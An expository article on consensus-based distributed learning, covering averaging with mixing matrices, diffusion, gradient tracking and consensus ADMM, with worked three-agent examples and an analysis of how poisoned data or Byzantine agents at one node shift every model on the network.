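# Consensus-based distributed learning on networks and its vulnerability to compromised inputs at single agents

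## Learning on a network without a central server

Consensus-based distributed learning methods train one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold but do not pool. Each party trains its own copy of the model on its own data. From time to time, it sends the copy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to the parties it is linked to, and replaces its own parameters with an average of theirs and its own. Repeated averaging makes the copies nearly identical, and the common model then reflects every party's data although no party has seen another's. Control engineers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have all contributed to the subject. Much of the recent work is about security, because averaging spreads the effects of corrupted data and false messages along with useful information.

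### One classifier, three hospitals

Many of the examples come from medicine. A single clinic may have too few cases of a rare disease to train a model on, and many clinics cannot or will not share patient data. *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* begins its case for joint training with these two obstacles. Saldanha, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection*, worked around both with breast MRI scans at three sites. University Hospital Zurich had scans from 272 patients, Cambridge University Hospitals had scans from 302, and a centre in Dresden held a public dataset of 651 patients from Duke Hospital in North Carolina. Each site kept its scans and trained a copy of the same neural network on them. After a fixed number of training batches, the sites exchanged parameters, averaged them in proportion to each site's contribution,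 and continued training from the average.

The team then tested the models on patients from two hospitals, in Aachen and Athens, that had not taken part in the training. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant case above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the Aachen patients, the joint model reached 0.807, while the models trained at a single site reached 0.743 (Dresden), 0.703 (Cambridge) and 0.538 (Zurich, which had only 69 malignant cases). On the Athens patients, the joint model reached 0.821 and the best single-site model 0.729.

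That comparison mostly shows that more data help. To test whether exchanging parameters works as well as pooling the records, Saldanha and colleagues split the training part of the Duke data among three machines in one laboratory. On held-out Duke patients, joint training gave an AUROC of 0.792 and pooled training 0.824. On the Aachen patients, joint training gave about 0.77 and pooled training about 0.74. They report no significant difference, which is believable given how much the scores varied between repetitions.

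*SwarmMAP* (Saldanha, Goepp and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to single-cell data, using three peers, each standing for an institution, to sort cells into types by their gene activity. The results were scored by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false assignments. Joint training matched pooled training on lung cells (0.982 for both) and came close on heart cells (0.934 against 0.958), but fell well short on the main cell types of the breast (0.809 against 0.970). None of these gaps was statistically significant, but there were only four pooled runs to compare with, so the breast result still calls for some caution. Joint training on the heart data also took 2,780 seconds, against 631 for pooled training, mostly because the peers had to wait for one another and exchange parameters.

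### Agents, neighbours and losses

In the general setting, participants such as the hospitals are called agents. Each agent holds local data, keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges messages only with its neighbours. A graph represents the network, with one node for each agent and an edge between each pair of neighbours. An agent's degree, d_i, is the number of its neighbours. A graph is connected if a chain of edges leads from every agent to every other.

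Training means lowering a loss. Write ℓ(x; z) for how badly a model with parameters x does on one example z, say one scan with its label. The local loss f_i(x) is the average of ℓ over the examples that agent i holds. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, a paper on tracing the influence of data through a network, take the global loss to be a weighted sum of the local ones. For a model x that all n agents share, it reads

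f(x) = q_1 f_1(x) + q_2 f_2(x) + … + q_n f_n(x),

where the q_i are nonnegative and sum to one. Equal q_i make every agent count the same. If q_i is proportional to the number of examples, every example counts the same, and among the three hospitals Dresden would have a share of about 0.53, Cambridge 0.25 and Zurich 0.22 (counting patients). The difficulty is that agent i can compute f_i and no other term of the sum. A model that minimises f_i may do badly elsewhere, as Zurich's did.

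Federated learning handles the same loss by using a central server. In each round, the participants send their models to the server, which averages them and returns the result. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a small working example for outlining organs in children's radiotherapy scans, with one client in Heidelberg and a second client and the server in Utrecht. Firewalls blocked a direct link, so the two sites exchanged models through a cloud folder. A server keeps the procedure simple, but whoever runs it controls the model, and according to *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, that can be enough to deter a competitor from joining.

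Swarm learning, the method the three hospitals used, is a borderline case of learning without a central server. *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* describes it as a fully meshed network with no central server, but *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* describes a server role that members assign by election and that moves between them during training. In *Decentralized Personalization for Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Gossip Contrastive Mutual Learning* (2025), a randomly selected participant does the averaging in each round. The arithmetic is much the same in all three accounts, and every participant ends the round with an average over all participants. Most of the theory of consensus-based learning deals with a harder situation, in which each agent hears from only a few neighbours and receives information from the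 rest of the network indirectly.

### How repeated averaging reaches agreement

The core of the method has no learning in it. Suppose that agent i merely holds a number x_i(0), perhaps a sensor reading, and that the agents want to settle on a common value. In every round agent i computes

x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t),

where w_ij is the weight that agent i gives agent j. The weight is zero unless j is a neighbour of i or i itself. The weights are nonnegative, and those of any one agent sum to one. Put into a table with one row per agent, they form the mixing matrix W, and the whole round becomes x(t+1) = W x(t). A model with millions of parameters changes nothing essential, since W acts on each parameter separately. In actual learning the agents also adjust their models to local data between rounds.

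The agents can agree only if the graph is connected, since otherwise separate groups would settle on separate values. It also helps if every agent keeps part of its own value (w_ii > 0, a self-loop in the graph). Without self-loops, two agents that start at 0 and 6 and each adopt the other's value will swap the two numbers forever.

Under both conditions, convergence has a short proof. Xiao, Boyd and Lall, in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*, trace its main idea to 1980s work by the control theorist John Tsitsiklis. An average never falls outside the range of the numbers averaged, so the largest value on the network cannot rise and the smallest cannot fall. Let D be the number of edges between the two agents that are farthest apart. After D rounds, every agent's value contains a positive share of every value from D rounds before; let β be the smallest such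 share. Each value is then below the old maximum by at least β times the old spread (the maximum minus the minimum), and above the old minimum by at least as much. Every D rounds therefore multiply the spread by 1 − 2β or less, so it shrinks to zero.

The value they agree on follows from a quantity that averaging leaves alone. For a mixing matrix of this kind there is exactly one row of positive numbers π = (π_1, …, π_n) that sums to one and satisfies πW = π. In linear algebra it is the left eigenvector of W for eigenvalue one, or the Perron vector. Multiplying the update by π gives

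πx(t+1) = πWx(t) = πx(t),

so the π-weighted average of the agents' values is the same in every round. In the limit all the values equal some number c, and the weighted average of identical numbers is that number. Hence

c = π_1 x_1(0) + π_2 x_2(0) + … + π_n x_n(0).

The entry π_k is the influence weight of agent k, its share in the final value. If the columns of W sum to one as well as the rows, W is doubly stochastic. Every influence weight then equals 1/n, and the agents reach the plain average. With other matrices, some agents have more influence than others.

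How long this takes depends on the eigenvalues of W. When W is symmetric, any set of values is a sum of patterns, and each round multiplies each pattern by its own eigenvalue. The pattern in which all agents hold the same value has eigenvalue 1, so it persists. The other patterns represent disagreement, and each round multiplies the size of the slowest-fading one by |λ_2|, the second-largest absolute eigenvalue. The spectral gap is γ = 1 − |λ_2|. After t rounds, the sum of the squared distances from the average is therefore at most (1 − γ)^(2t) times its starting value, as Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) state in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (gossip is another name for averaging among neighbours).

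Zhu and colleagues point out that federated averaging, which uses a central server, is equivalent to using a mixing matrix in which every entry is 1/n. This matrix has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its spectral gap is 1 and the agents reach agreement in a single round.

### Choosing the weights

On a sparse graph somebody has to pick the weights, preferably without a map of the whole network. Xiao and colleagues propose what they call Metropolis weights, after an algorithm for random sampling from which they adapt the rule. For two neighbours i and j,

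w_ij = 1 / (1 + max(d_i, d_j)),

and each agent keeps for itself whatever is left over to make its row sum to one. An agent needs only its own degree and those of its neighbours, which takes one exchange of messages. Since w_ij = w_ji, the columns sum to one too, and the limit is the plain average.

Take three agents in a line, with agent 2 in the middle. The end agents have degree 1 and the middle one has degree 2, so both edges get weight 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The rows of W are

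(2/3, 1/3, 0)
(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)
(0, 1/3, 2/3).

Let the starting values be 0, 3 and 6. In the first round agent 1 moves to 2/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 3 = 1, agent 2 to (0 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3, and agent 3 to 1/3 · 3 + 2/3 · 6 = 5.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 3 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 3 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 3 | 3.59 |
| 10 | 2.95 | 3 | 3.05 |

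The sum is 9 in every row because W is doubly stochastic. The eigenvalues of W are 1, 2/3 and 0, so the spectral gap is 1/3, and the end agents' distance from the average shrinks to exactly 2/3 of its previous value each round. With D = 2 and a smallest share β of 1/9, the proof above guarantees only a factor of 7/9 every two rounds, while the true factor is 4/9.

Long thin networks reach agreement much more slowly. With the same rule, thirty agents in a line have a spectral gap of about 0.004. They need about 270 rounds to cut their disagreement by a factor of e (about 2.7), while three agents need about two and a half.

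The speed of averaging depends on the weights as well as the network's structure. In *Fast linear iterations for distributed averaging*, Xiao and Boyd (2004) compared several weighting rules on one random graph of 50 nodes and 200 edges. Giving every edge the same weight, one over the largest degree in the network, took 34 rounds to reduce the error by a factor of e. A rule closely related to the Metropolis rule took 19, and the best symmetric weights took just under 10. However, finding the best weights requires solving an optimisation problem over the entire graph, and many of the optimal weights turned out to be negative. A negative weight can push an agent's value outside the range of its neighbours' values, so the simple proof no longer applies. Xiao and Boyd give a criterion that covers this case. The agents reach the plain average from any start if and only if the rows and columns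 of W sum to one and all eigenvalues apart from a single 1 have absolute value below 1.

Links in a real network come and go. Xiao and colleagues prove that agents who recompute their Metropolis weights in every round still reach the plain average as long as the graphs that keep recurring form a connected graph when combined, even if no single round's graph is connected. Without a limit on how long the links can take to connect all the agents, the error is not guaranteed to shrink at any steady rate.

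### Origins

The averaging rule is older than its use in computing. In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot described it for a group of people who each repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of those they trust. John French and Frank Harary had studied similar models of social power in the 1950s. Tsitsiklis addressed the problem for computers in his 1984 doctoral thesis at MIT, and in 1986, with Dimitri Bertsekas and Michael Athans, he analysed gradient methods on processors that are not synchronised. In 2009 Angelia Nedić and Asuman Ozdaglar introduced the form that most later work builds on, in which each agent has a private function to minimise and alternates between averaging with its neighbours and moving a step downhill on that function.

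### Where corruption can enter

Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems*, call an agent regular if it obeys the prescribed update rule. This definition is too broad for learning, since an agent can obey the rule on bad data. In learning, a regular agent must also have uncorrupted data.

An attacker may target the finished model instead of its training. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated bound ε, so that a model misclassifies it. For a scan, ε might limit how much any pixel's value may change, with ε small enough that a radiologist would see nothing odd. This attack can happen even when all the agents are honest and all the training data is clean, because the attacker only alters the scan before the model reads it.

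Data poisoning corrupts an agent's training data while the agent still follows the algorithm. The agent trains on the corrupted data, sends its true parameters and averages as the rule requires. The corruption may affect the features (the scans) or the labels, and corruption of the labels alone is called label poisoning. In the breast cancer network, each breast carried one label, malignant or benign, so write access to a hospital's list of labels would have been enough to poison them. The attack requires dishonesty only from whoever supplies or labels the data, and the hospital may not know about it.

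In the remaining case, the agent itself does not follow the algorithm. A Byzantine agent may send any message, including different messages to different neighbours in the same round. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting reports. Pirani and colleagues distinguish a Byzantine agent from a malicious one, which also makes up its values but sends the same value to all its neighbours, as it would have to over a radio broadcast. They allow both kinds to know the whole network and every agent's data, and to conspire. Gaucher and colleagues also count agents with faulty hardware or software as Byzantine, so bad intent is not required. The definition also covers everything a poisoned agent could do, since a Byzantine agent can send exactly the parameters that training on poisoned data would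 have produced.

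## How agents combine averaging with learning from local data

Averaging alone brings the agents to a mixture of their starting models, regardless of their data. To learn from its data, each agent must also lower its own loss f_i. The gradient ∇f_i(x) lists the slope of f_i in each parameter, and a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. The step size η scales this step. Most consensus-based methods alternate gradient steps with averaging. They differ in the order of the two operations and in what the agents send one another besides their models.

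### Two ways to order the steps

In the consensus update, the form that Nedić and Ozdaglar introduced in 2009, agent i averages its neighbours' models with its own and then subtracts a gradient taken at its own old model:

x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + … + w_in x_n(t) − η ∇f_i(x_i(t)).

In adapt-then-combine diffusion, each agent takes its gradient step first, and the agents then average the results:

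ψ_i(t) = x_i(t) − η ∇f_i(x_i(t)),
x_i(t+1) = w_i1 ψ_1(t) + … + w_in ψ_n(t).

Ali Sayed's group developed diffusion in the late 2000s for networks of sensors that learn from a continuous stream of measurements. In the combine-then-adapt version, each agent averages first and then takes the gradient at the averaged model. In *Diffusion Strategies Outperform Consensus Strategies for Distributed Estimation over Adaptive Networks*, Tu and Sayed (2012) find that consensus and both versions of diffusion need the same amount of arithmetic and the same number of messages per round, so an agent can use the better order without extra computation or communication.

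The three agents in a line show the difference between consensus and diffusion. They keep their Metropolis weights, and agent k now holds data with mean m_k, where the three means are 0, 3 and 6. Its loss is ½(w − m_k)², where w is the model's only parameter. The gradient at w is therefore w − m_k, and the equally weighted global loss has its minimum at 3. All three agents start at w = 0, with η = 0.1. Their first gradients are 0, −3 and −6, so the consensus update moves them to 0, 0.3 and 0.6. In diffusion, the agents then average these values using their Metropolis weights before the round ends, which gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

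| Round | Consensus update | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58, 1.23, 1.88 | 0.77, 1.23, 1.69 |
| 10 | 1.26, 1.95, 2.64 | 1.46, 1.95, 2.45 |
| 50 | 2.29, 2.98, 3.68 | 2.48, 2.98, 3.48 |
| Limit | 2.31, 3.00, 3.69 | 2.50, 3.00, 3.50 |

Both methods bring the network average to 3, but the agents never fully agree. Under the consensus update, agent 1 stops at 2.31, where averaging with agent 2 raises its value by 0.23 per round and its own gradient step lowers it by the same amount. For a step size η, the end agents stop 9η/(1 + 3η) from the optimum under consensus and 6η/(1 + 2η) under diffusion. Diffusion leaves less disagreement because it averages last, which shrinks the differences created by the latest gradient steps. Combine-then-adapt, which ends each round with a gradient step, leaves the end agents 0.75 from the optimum.

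### Why the order affects stability

A gradient method overshoots if its step size η is too large. An agent working alone with the loss ½(w − m_k)² multiplies its distance from m_k by 1 − η in every step, so it converges for any η below 2. Under diffusion, each round multiplies each pattern of differences between the agents by (1 − η)λ, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue in W. No λ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so diffusion is stable whenever the agents would be stable alone. Under the consensus update, the factor is λ − η. The path's eigenvalues are 1, 2/3 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 gives a factor of −η, so the consensus update is stable on the path only for η below 1.

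At η = 1.2, each agent would converge on its own, and diffusion would converge too. But under the consensus update, whenever the middle agent is on one side and both end agents are on the other, the difference between them changes sign and grows by 20% every round.

Tu and Sayed prove the general result for linear regression. Let L be the largest curvature (second derivative) of any local loss. If the step size η is below 2/L, each agent is stable when learning alone, and diffusion is also stable for any mixing matrix W. If W is symmetric, the consensus update requires η below (1 + λ_min)/L, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of W. This limit can be close to zero, because λ_min can be close to −1. In one of Tu and Sayed's simulations, two agents that would each converge alone give each other's model a weight of 0.85, and the consensus update diverges. In another, one agent would diverge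 alone, but diffusion stabilises the pair because that agent gives most of its weight to its stable neighbour.

They assume that all agents' data come from one true model, which would not hold for hospitals with different patients. For quadratic losses, though, stability depends on the curvatures and on W, not on where the minima are. Diffusion's speed advantage also disappears when the step size is small. On the path, both methods converge at the same rate for every η up to 1/6, so at η = 0.1 diffusion's only advantage is that the agents disagree less.

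### Where the models settle

Multiplying either update by the influence weights π shows what the network as a whole is doing. Averaging leaves the π-weighted average x̄ unchanged, since πW = π, so only the gradient steps move it:

x̄(t+1) = x̄(t) − η [π_1 ∇f_1(x_1(t)) + … + π_n ∇f_n(x_n(t))].

This is almost ordinary gradient descent on the loss Σ π_k f_k, except that each agent computes its gradient at its own model x_k instead of at x̄, so the approximation is good only while the agents' models are nearly equal.

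The agents' models nearly agree if the step size η is small. In each round, the gradient steps push the models apart by an amount proportional to η, and averaging with a symmetric W removes at least a fraction γ of the disagreement, where γ is the spectral gap of W. These effects balance when the disagreement is of order η/γ times the difference between the agents' gradients, so the squared disagreement is of order η².

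In *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*, Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023) prove this for both update orders, assuming smooth losses and a limit on how far the agents' gradients can differ. They work with perturbed training inputs, and ordinary training is the case in which the perturbation is zero. For a small constant step size η, the mean-square disagreement is eventually of order η². If the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, x̄ approaches the minimiser of Σ π_k f_k exponentially fast until its mean-square distance is of order η. If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, the approach is slower. For neural networks, which have non-convex losses, the theorem guarantees only that the network comes near a point where the gradient is almost zero.

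In the path example, the errors from using x_k instead of x̄ cancel because the three losses have equal curvature. If agent 3's loss had twice the curvature, the optimum would be 3.75, but diffusion with η = 0.1 would settle at 2.94, 3.59 and 4.24, with an average of 3.59. The disagreement between agents would then shift their average as well. Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026) describe the same feedback in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*. Differences between the starting models die out, but differing local gradients keep creating new differences between the models, which change the gradients that drive the average.

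The influence weights also determine which loss the network minimises. Palmieri and colleagues show that if every agent takes the plain mean of its own model and its neighbours' models, π_i is proportional to the agent's degree plus one, which on the path gives 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. With the means in the order 0, 3, 6, the target is still 3, by symmetry. If the middle agent held the data with mean 0 and the end agents held 3 and 6, the equally weighted optimum would still be 3, but the network's target would be 18/7, about 2.57. In their experiments, networks of different shapes learned almost identically when all agents had similar data, but performed differently when some classes of data were available only at certain agents.

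Earlier analyses often avoided the remaining disagreement by shrinking η towards zero over time. This works for a fixed dataset, but Tu and Sayed point out that on a stream of data the agents eventually stop learning, which is a problem if the data are changing.

### Noisy gradients, differing data and sparse networks

An agent with a large dataset estimates its gradient in each round by averaging the gradients of a few randomly drawn examples, instead of computing the full gradient. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Diffusion with these estimates is called decentralized stochastic gradient descent (decentralized SGD). Zhu and colleagues treat it as one case of a broader scheme in which each agent may apply any local optimiser before averaging.

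Cooperation reduces the effect of gradient noise. If every gradient on the path carries independent noise of variance σ², then at η = 0.1 the average of the three models eventually fluctuates with variance 0.018σ², about a third of the 0.053σ² for a lone agent. In 2017 Xiangru Lian and colleagues showed that decentralized SGD has a similar advantage for non-convex losses. Once training runs long enough, n agents reach a given accuracy in about 1/n of the rounds one agent would need, as they would with a central server.

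How long is long enough depends on the network. Anastasia Koloskova and colleagues gave the standard answer in 2020, in which a small spectral gap slows learning whether or not the agents' data differ. Experiments kept contradicting half of this. When the agents had similar data, a sparse ring trained about as well as a dense network. Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026), in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*, account for much of the discrepancy. For a symmetric, doubly stochastic W, they prove that the mean-square disagreement is at most

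24 ξ² η² (1 − p)/p² + 3 σ² η² S.

Here ξ bounds the heterogeneity, which is the root-mean-square distance between the agents' gradients and their average, and p is 1 − λ_2². When the spectral gap is small, p is about twice the gap. The factor S is the sum of λ_i²/(1 − λ_i²) over all eigenvalues except the first, divided by n. It replaces the 2020 analysis's factor of (1 − p)/p, which is the largest term in that sum.

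The reason for the change is that noise at different agents is independent. It spreads over all patterns of disagreement, and on most networks only a few of them fade slowly. Noise is also fresh in each round, so successive pushes partly cancel. Differences in data push the same agents in the same directions round after round, and they may lie entirely in the slowest pattern. On the three-agent path they do, since the means 0 and 6 pull the two ends apart. The size of the three factors for agents in a line with Metropolis weights shows how much this matters:

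| Agents in a line | Noise factor, 2020 | Noise factor S, 2026 | Heterogeneity factor (1 − p)/p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 136 | 6.9 | about 18,700 |

So a long, thin network handles noise fairly well but differing data badly. Takezawa and colleagues think the heterogeneity factor is a real limitation of decentralized SGD that no better analysis can remove. They also note that it may hurt less than the table suggests, because real datasets are often only moderately heterogeneous, and a model with enough parameters may fit every agent's data perfectly, in which case all local gradients vanish at the same point.

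The bound is still loose. On the three-agent path, where ξ² is 6, the bound without noise at η = 0.1 is 2.07, while the true mean-square disagreement is 0.17. The theory of training time is probably loose too. For agents with identical data on a ring and non-convex losses, the number of rounds before this n-fold saving begins grows as n⁷ in the 2020 analysis and as n⁵ in the new one, so doubling the number of agents would still multiply it by 32.

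To test whether the other eigenvalues matter in practice, Takezawa and colleagues built mixing matrices for 200 agents with the same p but different S, and gave every agent the whole MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The final loss rose with S. In a second experiment, 25 agents trained a small neural network on pictures of clothing, and accuracy fell as S rose even when the agents' data differed. This is compatible with their theorem, but in the theorem the spectral gap plays the larger role when data differ, so S may be a more useful guide to network design than the proof alone would justify.

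### Gradient tracking

Under decentralized SGD and the consensus update, an agent at the optimum would not stay there. At w = 3 the three agents' own gradients are 3, 0 and −3. They sum to zero, but each agent follows only its own. Gradient tracking, which several groups developed in the mid-2010s, gives each agent a running estimate g_i of the network's average gradient. The agents average these estimates with their neighbours just as they average their models. Alghunaim, Cai and Sayed (2026), in *On the Spectral Dependence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Tracking*, study the form

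x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij [x_j(t) − η g_j(t)],
g_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij g_j(t) + ∇f_i(x_i(t+1)) − ∇f_i(x_i(t)),

with g_i(0) = ∇f_i(x_i(0)). The sums run over agent i and its neighbours.

If W is doubly stochastic, averaging preserves the sum of the estimates, and the last two terms add the change in the local gradients. The sum of the g_i therefore always equals the sum of the current local gradients. Once the models stop changing, averaging makes the g_i equal, so each equals the average gradient. The models can stay constant only if this average is zero, which happens at the optimum.

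On the path, the first round gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, as diffusion does. Agent 1's own gradient is now 0.1, which would pull it back towards its data mean of 0. But its tracked gradient is −0.9, because it includes part of its neighbour's gradient, so the agent keeps moving up. After 10 rounds the agents are at 1.90, 1.95 and 2.01, much closer together than under diffusion. After 50 rounds all three are at 2.98, and they converge to exactly 3 without any reduction in η. The drawback is that every agent sends two vectors per round, its model and its gradient estimate.

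*Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) calls double stochasticity crucial for this method because without it the estimates would track a biased gradient. That is right if every agent should count equally. With other influence weights, by the same argument, the π-weighted average of the g_i equals the π-weighted average of the local gradients, so the network finds the exact minimiser of Σ π_k f_k. This may be what the participants want, for instance if hospitals should count in proportion to their number of patients.

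Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning*, compare two ways of giving the agents chosen shares q_k in the global loss. The agents can scale their local losses by these shares and mix with a doubly stochastic W, or they can leave the losses alone and use a W whose influence weights are the q_k. Agents can build such a W from their neighbours' degrees and shares. Before adding some extra weight on its own model, agent i gives neighbour j the weight

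(1/d_i) · min(1, q_j d_i / (q_i d_j)).

Both designs minimise the same loss. In the convergence bounds of Liu and colleagues, the second can converge faster even when its spectral gap is smaller, because unequal shares amplify disagreement among agents in the first. Liu and colleagues recommend giving agents with large shares proportionally more links.

Gradient tracking removes the error due to heterogeneity but not the error due to noise. For strongly convex losses, the leading noise term in the mean-square error falls as 1/n and does not depend on the network. A smaller term does depend on the network, by a factor of 1/γ³ in older analyses. Alghunaim and colleagues show that this cubic dependence can actually occur, even for two agents with identical losses. It occurs when an eigenvalue of W approaches −1, which means the agents nearly swap their values in each round instead of averaging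 them.

For symmetric matrices they obtain the milder factor θ₊/a + θ₋/b³. Here a is the distance from 1 to the largest eigenvalue below it, and b is the distance from −1 to the smallest eigenvalue. θ₊ and θ₋ are the numbers of nonnegative and negative eigenvalues, leaving out the eigenvalue 1, each divided by n. For thirty agents in a line with Metropolis weights, this factor is about 180, while 1/γ³ is about 20 million. If W has eigenvalues near −1, agents can avoid a large θ₋/b³ term by keeping at least half the weight for their own model, which makes all eigenvalues nonnegative but slows averaging.

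### Consensus ADMM

Consensus ADMM reaches the exact optimum by a different route. The initials stand for the alternating direction method of multipliers, an optimisation technique from the 1970s. The agents treat learning as a constrained problem, in which each minimises its own loss subject to the condition that neighbours' models are equal. Instead of taking one gradient step, agent i solves a small optimisation problem in every round and chooses as its new model the x that minimises

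f_i(x) + α_i · x + ρ Σ_j ‖x − ½(x_i(t) + x_j(t))‖²,

where j runs over its neighbours. The last term penalises distance from the midpoints between the agent's old model and its neighbours' old models, and ρ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The vector α_i is the agent's multiplier, which starts at zero. After exchanging new models with its neighbours, the agent adds ρ Σ_j (x_i(t+1) − x_j(t+1)) to it. If agent i's model stays above those of its neighbours, α_i keeps growing and makes large values of x more expensive, until the difference disappears. On the three-agent path the multipliers settle at −3, 0 and 3, which exactly cancel the local gradients 3, 0 and −3 at the optimum, so no agent has a reason to leave it. For convex losses on a connected graph the method converges for any positive ρ. Each round costs more computation than a gradient step, and with a neural network an agent can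 solve its local problem only approximately.

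## How a change at one agent reaches the others

When one agent's data change, every model on a connected network changes. The size of each change can be calculated exactly from the mixing matrix W and the step size η for quadratic losses, and approximated well for other smooth losses. The same equations show why an agent that ignores the algorithm can do far more damage than an agent with bad data.

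### The response to changed data

As on the three-agent path, let agent k hold data with mean m_k and have the loss ½(w − m_k)². Write x for the column of the agents' models and m for the column of their means. One round of the consensus update is then

x(t+1) = W x(t) − η (x(t) − m).

The models come to rest when x(t+1) = x(t) = x. Collecting the terms in x gives ((1 + η)I − W) x = ηm, where I is the identity matrix. Hence

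x = R m, with R = η ((1 + η)I − W)⁻¹.

The entry R_ik is the share of a change in agent k's data that appears in agent i's model. If m_k rises by 9, agent i's model rises by 9R_ik.

Each row of R sums to one. Averaging leaves a column of ones unchanged, so (1 + η)I − W multiplies it by η. The inverse divides it by η, and the factor η in R cancels this, so R also leaves the column unchanged. Thus if all the agents' means rise by 1, all the models rise by 1. The same argument with π on the left gives πR = π, so the π-weighted average of the shares in column k is π_k. The step size therefore does not affect how far agent k's data move the network's weighted average, only how unevenly the movement is spread across the individual agents.

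Expanding the inverse as a series shows how this unevenness arises:

R = η/(1 + η) · [I + W/(1 + η) + W²/(1 + η)² + …].

Each term W^t describes t rounds of averaging, so an agent's final model is a mixture of the means after 0, 1, 2 and more rounds. The average number of rounds in the mixture is 1/η. When the step size η is large, the data spread for only a few rounds, so a change at one agent mostly affects the agents near it.

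As η falls, the shares within each column of R even out. The definition of R can be written as (I − W)R = η(I − R). All terms of the series are nonnegative and the rows of R sum to one, so the entries of R lie between 0 and 1, and the right-hand side goes to zero with η. In the limit, averaging therefore leaves every column of R unchanged. On a connected graph, this is possible only if all entries in a column are equal. Since the weighted average of column k is π_k, every entry in it must then be π_k. So R tends to the matrix whose rows all equal π (written 1πᵀ when π is a column).

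### Corrupting one agent on the path

Suppose someone corrupts agent 1's data on the three-agent path so that its mean is 9 instead of 0. The other means stay at 3 and 6, the agents keep their Metropolis weights, and η is 0.1. All three agents still follow the algorithm.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus update, clean data | 2.31 | 3.00 | 3.69 |
| Consensus update, corrupted data | 6.48 | 5.73 | 5.79 |
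| Share of the change | 0.464 | 0.303 | 0.233 |
| Diffusion, clean data | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Diffusion, corrupted data | 6.25 | 6.00 | 5.75 |
| Share of the change | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

The average model moves from 3 to 6 under both methods, because the change of 9 at the corrupted agent is multiplied by that agent's influence weight of 1/3. Diffusion passes slightly more of the corruption to agents 2 and 3, for the same reason it leaves less disagreement between agents. Gradient tracking and consensus ADMM bring all agents to the exact optimum, so each of the three models would move by exactly 3.

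The corruption also makes the agents agree more closely. Under diffusion, the root-mean-square disagreement falls from 0.41 to 0.20, because the false mean of 9 happens to lie on the other side of the optimum from agent 2's mean of 3. Close agreement between the models is therefore not evidence that the data are clean.

### How far the effect travels

On three agents the shares are all of similar size. On a longer network they can differ enormously. With thirty agents in a line and Metropolis weights, a change in the data of agent 1, at one end, has the following effect:

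| Step size η | Share at agent 1 | Share at agent 10 | Share at agent 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.418 | 0.003 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.159 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| Towards 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The pattern follows from two effects that balance at an agent in the middle of the line. Let y_i be the change in agent i's model. Averaging pulls it towards its neighbours by (y_(i−1) + y_(i+1) − 2y_i)/3, and the agent's own unchanged data pull it back by ηy_i. The two are equal when the models stop changing, so if each hop multiplies the change by r, then r + 1/r = 2 + 3η. For η = 0.1 this gives r = 0.58, so the effect falls by 42% with every hop. For small η the effect falls by a factor of e over roughly 1/√(3η) hops, which is about 6 hops for η = 0.01 and 18 for η = 0.001. If the losses have curvature h instead of 1, ηh replaces η.

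So a large step size shields distant agents from a corrupted one. This is a weak defence, because it limits what they learn from other faraway agents' good data just as much. At η = 0.1, agent 30 learns almost nothing from the first half of the line.

### Losses that are not quadratic

For other smooth losses, the calculation is easiest when η is small. The agents then nearly agree on a model x* at which the weighted gradients cancel:

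π_1 ∇f_1(x*) + … + π_n ∇f_n(x*) = 0.

Now let corrupted data add a vector g to agent k's gradient. This leaves a surplus of π_k g, and the common model has to move by some amount d until the gradients cancel again. A small move d changes the weighted sum of gradients by about Hd, where H is the π-weighted average of the local Hessians (the Hessian is the matrix of a loss's second derivatives). Setting Hd + π_k g to zero gives

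d ≈ −π_k H⁻¹ g.

On the path, moving agent 1's mean to 9 adds g = −9 to its gradient. All curvatures are 1, so H = 1 and the shift is 9/3 = 3, as before. If agent 3's loss had twice the curvature, its gradient would change twice as fast as the estimate moved, so H would be 4/3 and the shift would be 2.25.

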